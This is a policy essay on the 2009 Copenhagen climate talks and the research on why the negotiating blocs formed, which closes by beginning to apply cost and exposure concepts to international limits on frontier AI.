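Governments arrived at Copenhagen with two sets of unfinished talks. The Kyoto track, begun in Montreal in 2005, covered new targets for industrialised countries. These would not have applied to the United States, which had never joined the protocol, or to any developing country. The convention track, begun in Bali in 2007, included all countries and covered emission cuts, adaptation, technology and money. Its draft had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

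Neither negotiating track could finish without the other. A month before the conference, Rajamani observed in *The Copenhagen Agreed Outcome* (2009) that governments could not agree on a new binding treaty without deciding what would become of Kyoto. The countries with Kyoto targets produced only about 30% of the world's emissions, and they did not want a second round of targets while the United States and China had no binding limits. Developing countries replied that Kyoto was the only treaty that bound rich countries, and they feared it would be replaced by something weaker.

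The table shows what the blocs' speakers, or leading members in the case of BASIC, asked for in Copenhagen.

| Bloc | Kyoto Protocol | Convention track |
|---|---|---|
| AOSIS | Keep it, with stronger targets | A second binding agreement, with cuts by all major emitters |
| LDC Group | Keep it, and keep its talks separate | Money and technology, above all for adaptation |
| Umbrella Group | Use it as the foundation for one new treaty | Binding commitments for all major economies |
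| BASIC | Keep it, with a second round of targets for rich countries | Carry out what governments had agreed in Bali, without a new protocol |
| EU | Build on it in a more inclusive agreement | Binding commitments for the United States and binding action by China |

Positions varied within the blocs. Japan and Russia insisted that the targets they offered were not meant for a mere extension of Kyoto, while Norway would have accepted either another Kyoto round or a single new treaty. South Africa wanted binding outcomes on both tracks, though it joined China and India in opposing the new protocols other countries had proposed.

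### Tuvalu stops the meeting

On 9 December, the third day, the plenary reached the agenda item on those proposals, submitted separately by Australia, Costa Rica, Japan, Tuvalu and the United States. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 December 2009* (2009) records that Tuvalu's draft would have complemented Kyoto and left it in force. The draft's goals were to keep warming well below 1.5°C and to bring greenhouse gases in the atmosphere down to 350 parts per million at most, a level that carbon dioxide alone had already passed.

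Tuvalu asked for a contact group, a formal working group on the item. AOSIS and several African countries, including Kenya and Senegal, supported the request. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Algeria, Nigeria, Venezuela and Ecuador wanted the president, the Danish minister Connie Hedegaard, to hold informal consultations instead. Forming a contact group required consensus, so Hedegaard said she had no choice but to consult informally. Tuvalu then proposed suspending the session until the parties had resolved the matter, and Hedegaard suspended it.

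*COP 15 meeting suspended to resolve differences on legal outcome* (Chee, 2009) sets out the opponents' legal argument. A contact group would have had to take up all five proposals, including the Australian and Japanese drafts, which would have merged the two tracks and created new commitments for developing countries. Kyoto might not have survived the merger. China told the islands that it sympathised with some of the proposals but doubted the intentions behind others.

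The worry about Kyoto was reasonable, but it also suited China and India. AOSIS wanted cuts from every major emitter, which by then included both countries. By defending Kyoto, they could refuse the islands' request without arguing against the islands' survival. Japan had also asked for a formal group, but Chee reports that developed countries stayed silent once developing countries began to disagree among themselves.

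Tuvalu tried again on Saturday. Its delegate said it was ironic that the world was waiting for some senators in the US Congress, and demanded that ministers at least have the option of signing a binding agreement. Papua New Guinea, another AOSIS member, said it did not support the AOSIS proposal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 December 2009* (2009). The parties never settled the matter, and the item passed to the next COP.

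### Text from the sky

Denmark had meanwhile prepared its own compromise. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup, 2010), based on interviews with Danish ministers and officials, describes two offices that worked against each other. Hedegaard's climate ministry wanted to build trust within the UN process. The prime minister's office had little faith in that process and preferred to test a draft agreement on other leaders in private. Its model was a 2002 EU summit where a Danish prime minister had brokered the union's enlargement. Thomas Becker, Denmark's most experienced climate negotiator, got on unusually well with developing-country delegates, but he resigned in October.

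The United States, Russia and China refused to attend a preparatory meeting unless they received the draft in advance, so the Danish prime minister's office sent it out, although Hedegaard had warned against circulating copies. On the second day of the conference, The Guardian published a version dated 27 November. It contained only the half on the convention track, which made it look as if Denmark intended to drop Kyoto. Sudan, which chaired the G77, denounced the text, though it had seen a draft before the conference. Yvo de Boer, the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, later wrote to his staff that the Danish paper had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop".

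Developing countries now treated every procedural step as a possible trap. On Monday 14 December, the African Group and the LDCs, with the rest of the G77, called for a halt to nearly everything except the talks on new Kyoto targets, because ministers' informal meetings had covered only the convention track. Two days later, Hedegaard handed the presidency to the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, and announced that Denmark would present two texts. China's delegate said the presidency could not "put forward text from the sky". Brazil, India and Sudan objected too, and the negotiators lost most of the day. The plenary on the convention track opened that evening, nine hours late, and the vice-president explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations".

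By Thursday, Denmark had withdrawn its texts, and the parties had returned to their own unfinished drafts. The EU, Japan, Canada, the Marshall Islands and others proposed a "friends of the chair" group, a small group of countries that tries to find a compromise for the rest. Earlier conferences had often ended with this kind of group. Sudan and Bolivia asked how it would stay transparent, and the G77 insisted on keeping it open to anyone.

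Some positions moved that day. US secretary of state Hillary Clinton said her country would work with others to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. French president Nicolas Sarkozy said that Kyoto could stay if an agreement required it. C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties* reports that many African and small island countries did not want to lose Clinton's offer, and that China's vice foreign minister appeared to accept some international scrutiny of China's actions only after that. The money was promised mainly to countries that the United States did not need to persuade about emissions. The offer may have served to make those countries impatient with China.

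### The last day

The leaders had expected to sign an agreement on Friday 18 December, but no text was ready. Twenty-six of them began drafting one themselves, in what Rasmussen later called the strangest political meeting in world history. China sent a senior diplomat to it, although its premier, Wen Jiabao, was in the city. The United States would not offer to cut its emissions by more than 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, and China resisted a global system for verifying emissions.

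China also refused to include the goal of halving global emissions by 2050, or even a figure for the rich countries' own cuts. "Why can't we even say what we ourselves are prepared to do?" asked the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. According to The Daily Beast, the British writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room, said the deleted figure was 80% by 2050. China may have refused because, by Jairam Ramesh's arithmetic about global targets, described above, the two figures together would have revealed the developing countries' share. Some thought 80% was far too low. In an article that He (2010) reposted on a mailing list, Martin Khor blamed Denmark, not China, for the failure. According to He, Khor's numbers implied that rich countries should cut emissions by at least 200%, which they could do only by removing carbon dioxide from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere.

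Obama's staff tried all day to arrange meetings with Wen and with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. That evening, Obama walked in on Wen and found the other three with him. The five leaders settled the remaining points, including inspection. Obama announced the deal to the press at about 10:30 pm and flew home before most delegates had seen the text.

When Obama made his announcement that night, a draft decision on the convention track still said that the next year's talks should produce "a legally binding instrument", but the version that reached the plenary omitted the phrase. According to C2ES, the United States and others argued for putting it back, and India and Saudi Arabia opposed them. Dialogue Earth's *The death of the legally binding treaty?* reports that India had proposed the deletion and that Merkel did not defend the phrase, even though a binding treaty was one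 of the EU's main aims.

### What the Accord contained

Bodansky (2010), in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, gives the main terms:

- The signatories recognised the need to keep warming below 2°C. They would review the Accord by 2015 and consider a limit of 1.5°C then, a concession to the small islands.
- Each industrialised country would choose its own target for 2020, including the base year and the accounting rules. Developing countries would list actions of their choice. The least developed countries and small islands could act voluntarily and with support.
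- Industrialised countries would provide close to $30 billion over the years 2010 to 2012, and jointly mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. They tied the larger sum to meaningful emission cuts and openness about them.
- Industrialised countries' cuts and payments would be open to international verification. Developing countries would check their own actions and report every two years, followed by "international consultations and analysis" that respected their sovereignty. Only actions that foreign money supported would face full international verification.

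The amount of money had caused surprisingly little trouble. A few days earlier, Ethiopia's prime minister, speaking for the African Group, had asked for $10 billion a year until 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020, almost exactly the sums in the Accord. However, he had also asked for at least half of the long-term money to go to the LDCs and small islands, and the Accord promised them only priority for adaptation funding. It also counted private investment towards the $100 billion, which made that target easier to meet.

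BASIC gave up more on inspection than the soft wording suggests. Bodansky points out that large developing countries agreed for the first time to enter their plans in an international document and let outsiders examine them, even when they funded the plans entirely themselves. India had come to Copenhagen determined to prevent such checks. But the Accord did not define "consultations and analysis", so the main bargaining over inspection was still to come.

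### Why the conference only took note

The closing plenary began at three o'clock on Saturday morning. Rasmussen presented the Accord, gave delegates an hour to read it and tried to suspend the meeting. Several delegates objected. Bolivia's delegate resented having sixty minutes to decide about the lives of millions. Tuvalu's chief negotiator, Ian Fry, said the promised money was payment for betraying his people and that "our future is not for sale". Sudan's delegate compared the Accord's effect on Africa to the Holocaust, and several countries demanded that he withdraw the remark. Venezuela, Cuba and Nicaragua also opposed adoption. Costa Rica wanted to issue the text only as information, but later expressed support for the Accord.

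Most of the objectors complained about the procedure. About 25 countries had written the Accord without authorisation from the more than 160 others, which waited outside. Tuvalu also objected to the content, because the text offered no insurance scheme and no guarantee that Kyoto would continue. The objectors differed in their exposure to climate change and in what emissions cuts would cost them. Tuvalu had strong reasons to demand deeper cuts, while Venezuela and Sudan exported oil. They shared their exclusion from the drafting, except that Sudan had been invited to the small group.

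But AOSIS, the LDCs and the African Group, which spoke for the poor and exposed countries, all urged the conference to adopt the Accord. Grenada, which chaired AOSIS, had helped draft it and called the process "sincere and legitimate". The Maldives regretted that the Accord set no firm 1.5°C limit but pleaded with other developing countries to keep it alive. Meilstrup writes that most of the poorest nations would rather have seen Copenhagen fail than support a weak outcome, but accepted one when they had to choose. The Accord came with money, and they could not expect a stronger text from another night of talks.

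Britain proposed adopting the Accord and recording the names of the objectors. Rasmussen replied that the consensus rule did not allow it, and suspended the meeting shortly after eight. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, then helped broker a compromise on the conference floor. At 10:35, a vice-president from the Bahamas proposed that the COP "take note" of the Accord, and nobody objected. By taking note of a text, the COP acknowledges that it exists without approving it, so the Accord gave the UNFCCC's bodies no instructions. Countries that supported the Accord could add their names to it.

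China's delegate still questioned what it would mean to associate with something that a "very small group" had negotiated, although his own premier had been part of that group. The American delegate asked what leaders who had been in the room understood by the words "have agreed". By 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries with over 80% of global emissions had submitted plans or declared support. Brazil, South Africa, India and China had sent plans without expressly associating themselves with the Accord. Global Issues' *Copenhagen Accord Not Legal, Kyoto Protocol Is* (2010) reported that in January their ministers had called the two-track talks the only legitimate route to a binding treaty.

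### Competing explanations

The cost of cutting emissions explains much of the deadlock. BASIC resisted any number that others could use to calculate a future limit on its growth, the United States would not improve its offer, and the islands wanted both to do more. But cost does not explain why China published a demanding pledge but refused to make it binding, since its steel mills and power stations would cost the same to clean up either way. A binding pledge is harder to abandon if growth is faster than expected, and it sets a precedent for the next round. China was apparently willing to bear the cost as long as it could still control it.

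In a later policy brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, *The International Climate Change Regime*, Bodansky argues that the United States and China disagreed about the basic design of a treaty. The United States insisted that commitments bind developing countries as well as developed ones, though their content could differ. China would not accept any legal commitment to limit its emissions, however lenient. Countries with Kyoto targets would not renew them unless the United States and China both joined in. No chair could have found a treaty that met all these conditions. In Bodansky's view, the Accord achieved about as much as anyone could reasonably have expected, because everyone made a pledge, as the Americans wanted, and nobody was legally bound, as China wanted.

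Both positions reflected domestic politics. Christoff (2010), in *Cold climate in Copenhagen*, attributes much of the result to institutions and circumstances in the two countries. Obama had hoped to bring a climate law to Copenhagen, but in the autumn it became clear that Congress would not pass one in time. *Copenhagen and the consequences* describes this as a blow to the chances of a treaty. After the Senate's treatment of Kyoto, Obama could not safely promise more than it might accept.

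Many people in Europe blamed China. Dialogue Earth cites diplomatic insiders who thought China had wrecked the binding approach because it and India would face pressure to accept binding targets by 2020 once the United States joined a treaty. Lynas also accused China of arranging for Western leaders to take the blame. Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) found China's part more muddled. The deletion of the binding aim is well documented and fits Bodansky's account. The evidence for a plot is much weaker, since it comes mostly from unnamed insiders and one witness who attended as an adviser to the Maldives.

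Denmark's mistakes mattered too, but events a year later suggest their importance was limited. In Cancún, with Mexico in the chair and the main positions largely unchanged, the parties formally adopted most of the Accord's content, including the pledges, the inspection rules and the $100 billion goal, but still did not agree on a binding treaty. Better chairing could therefore get a deal through the plenary, as Mexico did over Bolivia's objection, but it could not reconcile the American and Chinese demands. Shortly before Cancún, Bodansky saw no reason to expect a better outcome there and thought negotiators would probably whittle the Accord away, so he had underestimated the chair's ability to get a deal through.

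Writers from developing countries argue instead that rich states came to Copenhagen to escape Kyoto. Down To Earth's *Copenhagen According to USA* warned that the Accord could replace two years of multilateral drafts as the starting point for future talks, which it said would be disastrous for the developing world. Shamsuddoha, writing for a Bangladeshi campaign group in *Global climate*, denied that the Accord was a collective effort. They were right about Kyoto, since Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for its second round. Later talks also built on the Accord. But their account explains the quarrel over Tuvalu's proposal less well, because China and India rejected it even though it would have kept Kyoto and added a second treaty.

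### New coalitions across the old line

After Copenhagen, several governments concluded that talks between a rich bloc and a poor bloc would fail again. *The Role of Alliances in International Climate Policy after Paris* (Hirsch, 2016) describes the alliances they formed, some of which deliberately included both rich and poor countries.

| Coalition | First appeared | Members | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
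| Cartagena Dialogue | 2010 | About 30 countries from North and South, and the EU | Find common ground for an ambitious agreement |
| Durban Alliance | 2011 | The EU, AOSIS and LDCs, with some African and Latin American support | Start talks on a new agreement by 2015 |
| AILAC | 2012 | A group of Latin American countries, including Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica | More ambitious climate policy |
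| Like-Minded Developing Countries | 2012 | Around 15 core members, including China, India and Saudi Arabia | Keep the division between Annex I and everyone else |
| High Ambition Coalition | 2015 | More than 90 countries, rich and poor | A strong Paris Agreement |

The Cartagena Dialogue is a forum where officials meet without negotiating for anyone. AILAC, the Independent Association of Latin America and the Caribbean, negotiates as a bloc. Its members belonged to the G77 or had close ties to it, but they no longer wanted to wait for rich countries before making their own commitments.

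At the Durban conference in 2011, the EU offered to accept a second round of Kyoto targets if all countries would start negotiating a new agreement with legal force. Support from AOSIS and the LDCs made it hard for China and India to present their resistance as a defence of the poor, and the conference set a 2015 deadline for concluding an agreement "applicable to all Parties". In return, the developing countries kept Kyoto for a few more years, though with fewer members.

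The Like-Minded Developing Countries formed the following year in response. They wanted to restore the unity of the G77 and preserve the 1992 division of countries into two lists with different duties. Leadership passed from China to India and then to Saudi Arabia. The group lost influence before Paris as China partly withdrew and other members resented Saudi dominance. China's position had also changed. In November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' emission pledges for the new agreement. China, which had refused to discuss a peak year in Copenhagen, promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

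The High Ambition Coalition appeared publicly on 9 December 2015, three days before the Paris conference ended. Its members wanted a reference to 1.5°C, a long-term emissions goal and a review every five years. Australia, Canada and Brazil joined in the final days, which drew members away from both the Umbrella Group and BASIC. Hirsch thinks the coalition decisively influenced the agreement and that its public celebration made it almost impossible for anyone to object at the end. The coalition probably helped with the temperature limit and the reviews, but it came too late to shape the emission pledges, the most important part of the deal, because most countries had submitted them before the conference opened.

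Hirsch also found that experts from developing countries tend to prefer alliances among equals because they expect more trust in them, while experts from industrialised countries favour mixed alliances. The mixed alliances worked in Durban and Paris, but the Durban Alliance never came together again in the same form.

### Pledges that nobody has to add up

The Paris Agreement loosened the deadlock mainly by letting each country set its own limit, so that countries no longer had to divide a shared one. Suppose three countries agree to limit their joint emissions to 60 units. If the first insists on 30 and the second on 24, only 6 remain for the third. Any increase in one country's share must come out of another's, so they have to agree on who deserves what, and each has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If each country instead sets its own limit, the third can offer 26 without requiring the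 others to cut more. But their emissions then total 80 units, a third above the limit they wanted.

The Harvard Kennedy School credits the Copenhagen Accord with preparing the way for this system. The Paris Agreement added some legal force. Every party must submit a pledge, renew it every five years and report on its progress, but the agreement does not oblige any party to achieve its pledge. The United States got a treaty with the same basic duties for everyone, and China got to set its own target. Obama also avoided a Senate vote, because his lawyers judged that he could join an agreement without binding targets on his own authority. Developed countries still had to provide money and were expected to take the lead in cutting emissions, so the old division survived in a weaker form.

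When governments adopted the agreement, they noted in the accompanying decision that their pledges would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while a path to 2°C required 40 billion. To close the gap, they would have had to emit 27% less than they had promised, and even less for 1.5°C. In 2010, Bodansky had also found that the pledges under the Accord did not put the world on course for 2°C. The reviews every five years are supposed to narrow the gap by embarrassing governments into making stronger pledges, but no government has to respond.

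The costs remained, and disputes over who should bear them moved to subjects on which countries still need a common text, such as finance. In 2024, the LDCs and small islands walked out of a meeting on finance in Baku.

### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in Belém in November 2025, more than 80 countries called for a roadmap away from fossil fuels. They included EU members, small islands and several Latin American countries, much the same mixture as in Durban and Paris. Opponents included Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters, Russia and India. The final decision did not mention fossil fuels. It called for efforts to triple adaptation finance by 2035, which the LDCs had demanded, and it set up talks on trade measures, which BASIC and the Like-Minded Developing Countries wanted because of the EU's border charge. As COP president, Brazil promised to write a roadmap outside the formal negotiations,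 which left it at odds with its BASIC partners.

A roadmap revives the dispute that self-chosen pledges had avoided. It would give all countries a common task, and most of the cost would fall on those that sell oil and gas or burn a lot of coal. Those countries have less to fear from pledges, which let them decide how quickly to change.

Similar divisions appeared a year later at COP31 in Antalya. Carbon Brief reported that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the "Antalya pact", which lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Rich countries were among the objectors this time, whereas in Copenhagen a few developing countries had blocked a deal that the largest powers had made and most poor countries were prepared to accept. Accounts differ on how many poor countries sided with the rich objectors in Antalya.

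## Did shared costs create the blocs, or did the treaty's own categories?

The effects of costs and categories are hard to separate, because who had to pay depended on the treaty's lists. Governments had put countries on the Annex I list largely because those countries were rich and emitted a lot. Once Kyoto set targets only for industrialised countries, a Japanese steelmaker could face costs under the treaty that a similar firm in South Korea did not. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by counting what negotiators wrote and said. Their results suggest that the lists deepened the division between rich and poor countries, but the lists cannot explain why smaller blocs formed on each side.

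### What governments asked for before Copenhagen

Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, coded 43 UNFCCC documents from the two years before the Copenhagen conference, more than 1,600 pages of proposed treaty text. Where a country had submitted nothing of its own, they used its group's position. They also interviewed delegates from 56 countries, whose answers matched the coded positions closely on emission cuts (a correlation of 0.92) and fairly well on money (0.69).

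They recorded how far each government wanted the Annex I countries as a whole to cut emissions by 2020. Annex I governments wanted a 31.1% cut on average, and the others wanted 42.2%. Russia asked for the least, 25%, and Bolivia for the most, 49%. The cost explanation predicts that the countries that would have to make the cuts would ask for smaller ones, as they did, but those countries had to make the cuts because the treaty listed them in Annex I.

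Bailer and Weiler then tested which kinds of country took more "cooperative" positions, meaning positions close to the median of all those recorded. They treat the median as the most likely place for a compromise. A cooperative position in this sense need not be ambitious. The median demand was 42.5%, so Bolivia's 49% and a demand for 36% count as equally cooperative.

They did the same for the money rich countries should provide to cut emissions elsewhere. Their scale runs from 0, for purely voluntary payments, to 100, for compulsory payments of at least 2% of GDP. The table shows how each characteristic changed a country's distance from the median, with the others held constant.

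| Characteristic | Position on emission cuts | Position on money |
|---|---|---|
| Greater exposure | No clear effect | Closer, by about 23% per point on the exposure index |
| Larger economy | Further away (6.0 points for the largest, 2.4 for the smallest) | Further away |
| More democratic | No clear effect | Closer, by about 8% per step on the democracy index |
| Larger share of GDP from oil, gas and coal | No clear effect | No clear effect |
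| On the Annex I list | Further away (8.9 points, against 2.8 for others) | Closer (4.9 points, against 12.8 for others) |

Exposed countries compromised over money but not over cuts, perhaps because their survival depended on the cuts. Bailer and Weiler think that democracies protected their industries from deep cuts and offered money as compensation. A delegate from Botswana told them that rich countries would withhold voluntary funds from countries that disagreed about targets. The compensation was modest. The median score on money was 66.7, roughly equivalent to negotiated contributions topped up from carbon markets, while compulsory payments of even 0.1% of GDP would have scored 85.

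The Annex I countries were far from the median on cuts partly because most countries in the sample were developing countries. The median was therefore almost exactly the developing countries' position, and any country that wanted much smaller cuts looked uncooperative.

Of these measures, the share of GDP from fossil fuels is the closest to abatement cost, and it did not predict a country's distance from the median. This is limited evidence against the cost explanation, because distance from the median does not show whether a country wanted larger or smaller cuts than the others. The question was also about cuts by Annex I countries. An oil exporter outside Annex I would not have to make those cuts, although it might lose customers.

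### How a list can make a coalition

Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, proposed the "constructed peer group" hypothesis, which holds that a treaty can create opposing sides by dividing its members into groups. Blocs such as AOSIS bring together countries that already want similar things. The countries outside Annex I had much less in common, but the treaty exempted all of them from targets, which gave them a shared interest in keeping the exemption. Annex I countries gained a shared interest in ending it, or at least in loosening their own duties.

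Castro and colleagues also describe two effects that any bloc can have. Delegates who meet often may come to trust one another and think alike. If countries settle their positions in separate groups first, the groups may also end up further apart, much as primary elections can produce candidates far from the average voter. Suppose that six countries want cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. In a joint meeting, the two in the middle are ten points apart. If the lower three and the upper three each agree on their own middle position first, they arrive with 20 and 50%, thirty points apart.

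To test the hypothesis, the researchers counted how often countries supported nine prominent participants, including the EU, the United States, China and AOSIS, in open meetings from December 2007 to December 2009. They compared Annex I countries with otherwise similar countries outside the list and found that being on the list influenced whom a country supported. At the time, only one bloc, the small Environmental Integrity Group, had members both on and off the list.

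### Who supported whom from 1995 to 2013

The test covered only two years, so it could not show whether the division grew or what caused it. Castro and Kammerer extended the test to nineteen years in *The institutionalization of a cleavage* (2021). They used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily reports to record each time one country or bloc supported or opposed another. In November 1999, for example, the EU suggested agreeing on wider participation in limiting emissions, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. Castro and Kammerer coded this as China and India opposing the EU and agreeing with each other.

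They modelled 58,461 such interactions, most of them friendly. The model controlled for income, emissions, exposure, population, democracy, forests and fossil fuel earnings, as well as trade, aid, region and membership of the same bloc. One version also accounted for how the countries had previously treated each other and each other's allies. Being on the same side of the Annex divide raised the predicted probability of cooperation by 7 to 27%, depending on the side and the topic.

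The coefficients from the version with past behaviour convert to odds, meaning the expected number of friendly interactions per hostile one. The table compares these odds with those for a pair from opposite sides discussing the same topic.

| Pair of countries | Emission cuts | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Both outside Annex I | 12 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| Both in Annex I | 2.2 times as high | 1.6 times as high |

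Non-Annex I countries were more united than Annex I countries, even though they differed much more in emissions, exposure and political systems. If similarity had held each side together, Annex I countries should have cooperated more. The gap was widest on emission cuts, where non-Annex I countries had an exemption to defend, while the EU and the United States led opposing camps within Annex I.

Castro and Kammerer found that interactions became more frequent in busy years, such as 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and 2009, but that countries on the same side did not grow steadily closer. A sense of group identity should have strengthened over the years as delegates got to know one another. The exemption therefore explains the pattern better than similarity or identity does.

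The case against group identity is the weaker part of this argument. Developing countries became more unequal over the period, which may have hidden a growth in solidarity. Nearly all of them also belonged to the G77, which was almost thirty years old when governments drew up the lists, so some of their solidarity probably predated the exemption. When Castro and Kammerer accounted for shared G77 membership, the effect of the lists weakened but did not disappear.

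### Argentina's offer

In 1998, Argentina announced that it wanted to adopt a voluntary emissions target. Neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol let a developing country do this while keeping its exemption. Argentina would therefore have had to join the Annex I countries, and might have lost development aid as a result. Other developing countries fiercely opposed the plan, and it failed.

An Argentine target would not have made it more expensive for other countries to replace their power stations, and countries exposed to climate harm would have gained slightly from it. But *The politicization of the climate* (Castro and Kammerer, 2017), an earlier version of their study, reports that the opponents feared more pressure to accept targets themselves. Countries with very different costs therefore had the same reason to object, since each was less likely to face a target as long as no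 other developing country accepted one.

Kazakhstan met similar resistance when it asked to join Annex I in 1999. Six European countries had joined two years earlier, but Kazakhstan had much more in common with developing countries, several of which saw its request as a dangerous precedent. In 2001, it used another article of the convention to volunteer for a target, mainly because it hoped to earn money in Kyoto's carbon markets. To take part in them, it also needed three quarters of the parties to ratify an amendment to the protocol. Too few had done so by the end of 2012, when the first round of targets ended. Some of the delay came from doubts about whether the proposed targets were strict enough.

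Developing countries defended their freedom from paying in much the same way. According to Carbon Brief, their resistance to expanding the list of donors in 2015 reunited the G77, which had seemed to be splitting.

### Do members of a bloc sound alike?

*Institutional Roots of International Alliances* (Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen, 2023) examines whether countries in the same bloc have the same concerns, which is different from supporting one another in a meeting. The researchers compared 959 speeches that 169 countries gave at the yearly conferences from 2010 to 2016. They used software to infer the meaning of words from context, then scored how similar each pair of countries' speeches were. Finally, they compared pairs from the same bloc with other pairs, allowing for Annex status, climate risk, income, distance, language, alliances and votes at the UN.

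BASIC members' speeches were more alike than expected by 0.68 standard deviations, a measure of how much pairs usually differ. The estimate was 0.39 for both the least developed countries and the Umbrella Group, though less certain for the Umbrella Group, and about zero for AOSIS. Canada and Australia made nearly the same argument in Durban in 2011, that any agreement must cover all major emitters, but neither sounded much like Ukraine. Singapore's speeches resembled those of Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands less than the average pair of countries' speeches resembled each other.

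Before the adjustments, speeches by pairs of AOSIS members were somewhat more alike than those by other pairs of countries (0.27). The adjustments removed the influence of distance and climate risk, which had helped bring the islands together, so the AOSIS result is compatible with the islands having a common position. BASIC's high score rests on only six pairs of countries. Two governments can also talk about the same subjects and disagree about them. The model's characteristics together explain only about 8% of the variation.

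After the adjustments, pairs of developing countries did not sound significantly more alike than pairs from opposite sides. Yet Castro and Kammerer found developing countries very ready to support one another. The studies cover different years, but their results are compatible if developing countries had many different concerns and all wanted to keep the same exemption.

### When polluters also export

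Emissions per head and the size of the fossil fuel industry are rough guides to what emission limits would cost a country. Genovese (2019) argues in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade* that these limits hurt a polluting industry most if it also trades heavily. A firm that sells only at home can pass the cost on to its customers, but an exporter that raises its prices may lose orders to competitors in countries with weaker rules.

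Genovese used governments' reports to the UNFCCC to score the positions of 115 countries on 43 issues for 2001–2004 and 2008–2011. Governments were less supportive of climate cooperation when the same sector, whether farming, mining or manufacturing, had both high emissions and a lot of trade. Neither emissions nor trade alone predicted their support. Nigeria and Botswana, for example, each got about a quarter of their emissions from farming, but Nigeria traded far more farm goods and took a less cooperative position.

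Genovese also analysed 73 submissions from business associations and found that those representing polluting, trade-dependent sectors used vaguer language. Genovese takes vagueness as a sign of reluctance, which seems plausible but hard to verify. Of the 73 submissions, 68 came from associations in OECD countries.

The results for governments may help explain why Bailer and Weiler found no effect of fossil fuels alone. They also suggest another way the lists affected costs. South Korea had no target, so a Japanese target threatened Japanese exporters' sales more than it would have if both countries had accepted similar targets.

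### Blocs that outlive their purpose

*Fragmentation in the climate change negotiations* found that blocs usually persist when costs and treaty rules change. The Umbrella Group won much of the flexibility it wanted under Kyoto in 2001 and still negotiates together. BASIC still meets, long after the Copenhagen conference it was formed for. The Paris Agreement ended the system in which only listed countries had targets, but the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which had organised to defend the lists, have carried on.

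Negotiating groups tend to last because keeping one going takes little, and a country that leaves loses shared staff and information. Some have not lasted. For example, a group made up of Central Asian and Caucasus countries, Albania and Moldova was inactive by 2010. But a bloc's membership today may reflect the costs and rules of twenty years ago. Climate Policy Info Hub notes that the Umbrella Group divided into separate positions over time, which suggests that something besides a common position kept it together.

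### What the records cannot show

None of these researchers could observe what governments really wanted. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, points out that a stated position may be a tactic and that nobody can measure the preference behind it. A government that would settle for a 35% cut in emissions may ask for 45%. A government also risks little by saying what a group should do. No government in Bailer and Weiler's data asked for a combined cut of less than 25% from the Annex I countries, but the United States offered to cut its own emissions by only 17% from 2005 levels.

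Weiler found that governments with extreme positions were less successful in the talks that led to the Cancún agreements of 2010. This is weak evidence against exaggerating, because Weiler measured success by how close the outcome came to a country's original position. An extreme position was likely to score badly even if it had moved the outcome in the country's favor.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes statements to particular countries only in meetings open to observers, while delegates probably make the real decisions behind closed doors. Bailer and Weiler filled gaps in their data from written submissions with group positions, so some members of a bloc look alike because of that method. Castro (2020), in *National interests and coalition positions on climate change*, adds that countries tend to join groups they already agree with. Similar positions among allies therefore do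 not show that the alliance caused the similarity.

A more serious problem in separating costs from categories is that nobody measured abatement cost directly. Income, emissions per head and fossil fuel earnings serve as proxies for it, and they may be poor ones. If two developing countries supported each other because both expected cuts to be expensive, and the proxies didn't capture that expense, the effect of cost would appear in the model as an effect of the lists.

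Researchers also cannot rerun the climate talks without the lists. Castro and Kammerer rely on the overlap between the two sides, since some countries outside Annex I are richer or more polluting than some on it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone offers a partial comparison. It gave developing countries more time and technical help but did not exempt them completely, and many scholars credit this design for the protocol's success. But industry also found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly, while fossil fuels had no similarly easy replacement in 1992.

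### How far cost explains each bloc

The islands founded AOSIS two years before governments adopted the lists, so the lists cannot have created it. Exposure to climate change explains most of its membership and its main demand. The cost of cutting emissions explains little, since its members had no targets. The prospect of earnings did divide them over forests, however.

Cost explains the Umbrella Group moderately well. The treaty's lists cannot explain why the group's members and the EU formed separate blocs, since both were on the Annex I side. Predicted GDP losses gave the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand more reason than Europe to seek looser rules. This was not true of Japan, and Russia had emissions permits to sell.

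Shared costs and the treaty's categories together explain what BASIC demanded in Copenhagen. A cap threatened fast-growing economies, and the treaty's lists gave those economies an exemption to defend. But the two factors don't explain BASIC's membership, since Mexico and South Korea were also outside Annex I and Brazil had less to fear from a cap than China did.

The LDC Group is the clearest case of a bloc that follows an official category. Its members have similar needs because they are poor, but membership depends on whether the UN classifies a country as least developed. Climate negotiators have attached benefits to that classification, such as free registration for projects under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. A country that grows richer can lose the classification even if its exposure to climate change and the cost of cutting its emissions have not changed.

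## Who would pay for a limit on frontier AI, and who is exposed to the risks?

Cost and exposure were a rough guide to what governments wanted in the climate talks, but both need new definitions for AI. The cost of a limit on frontier AI is what a country gives up, as a share of its income, when it and others accept a cap, slowdown or halt. Its exposure is the harm it can expect if nobody limits AI.

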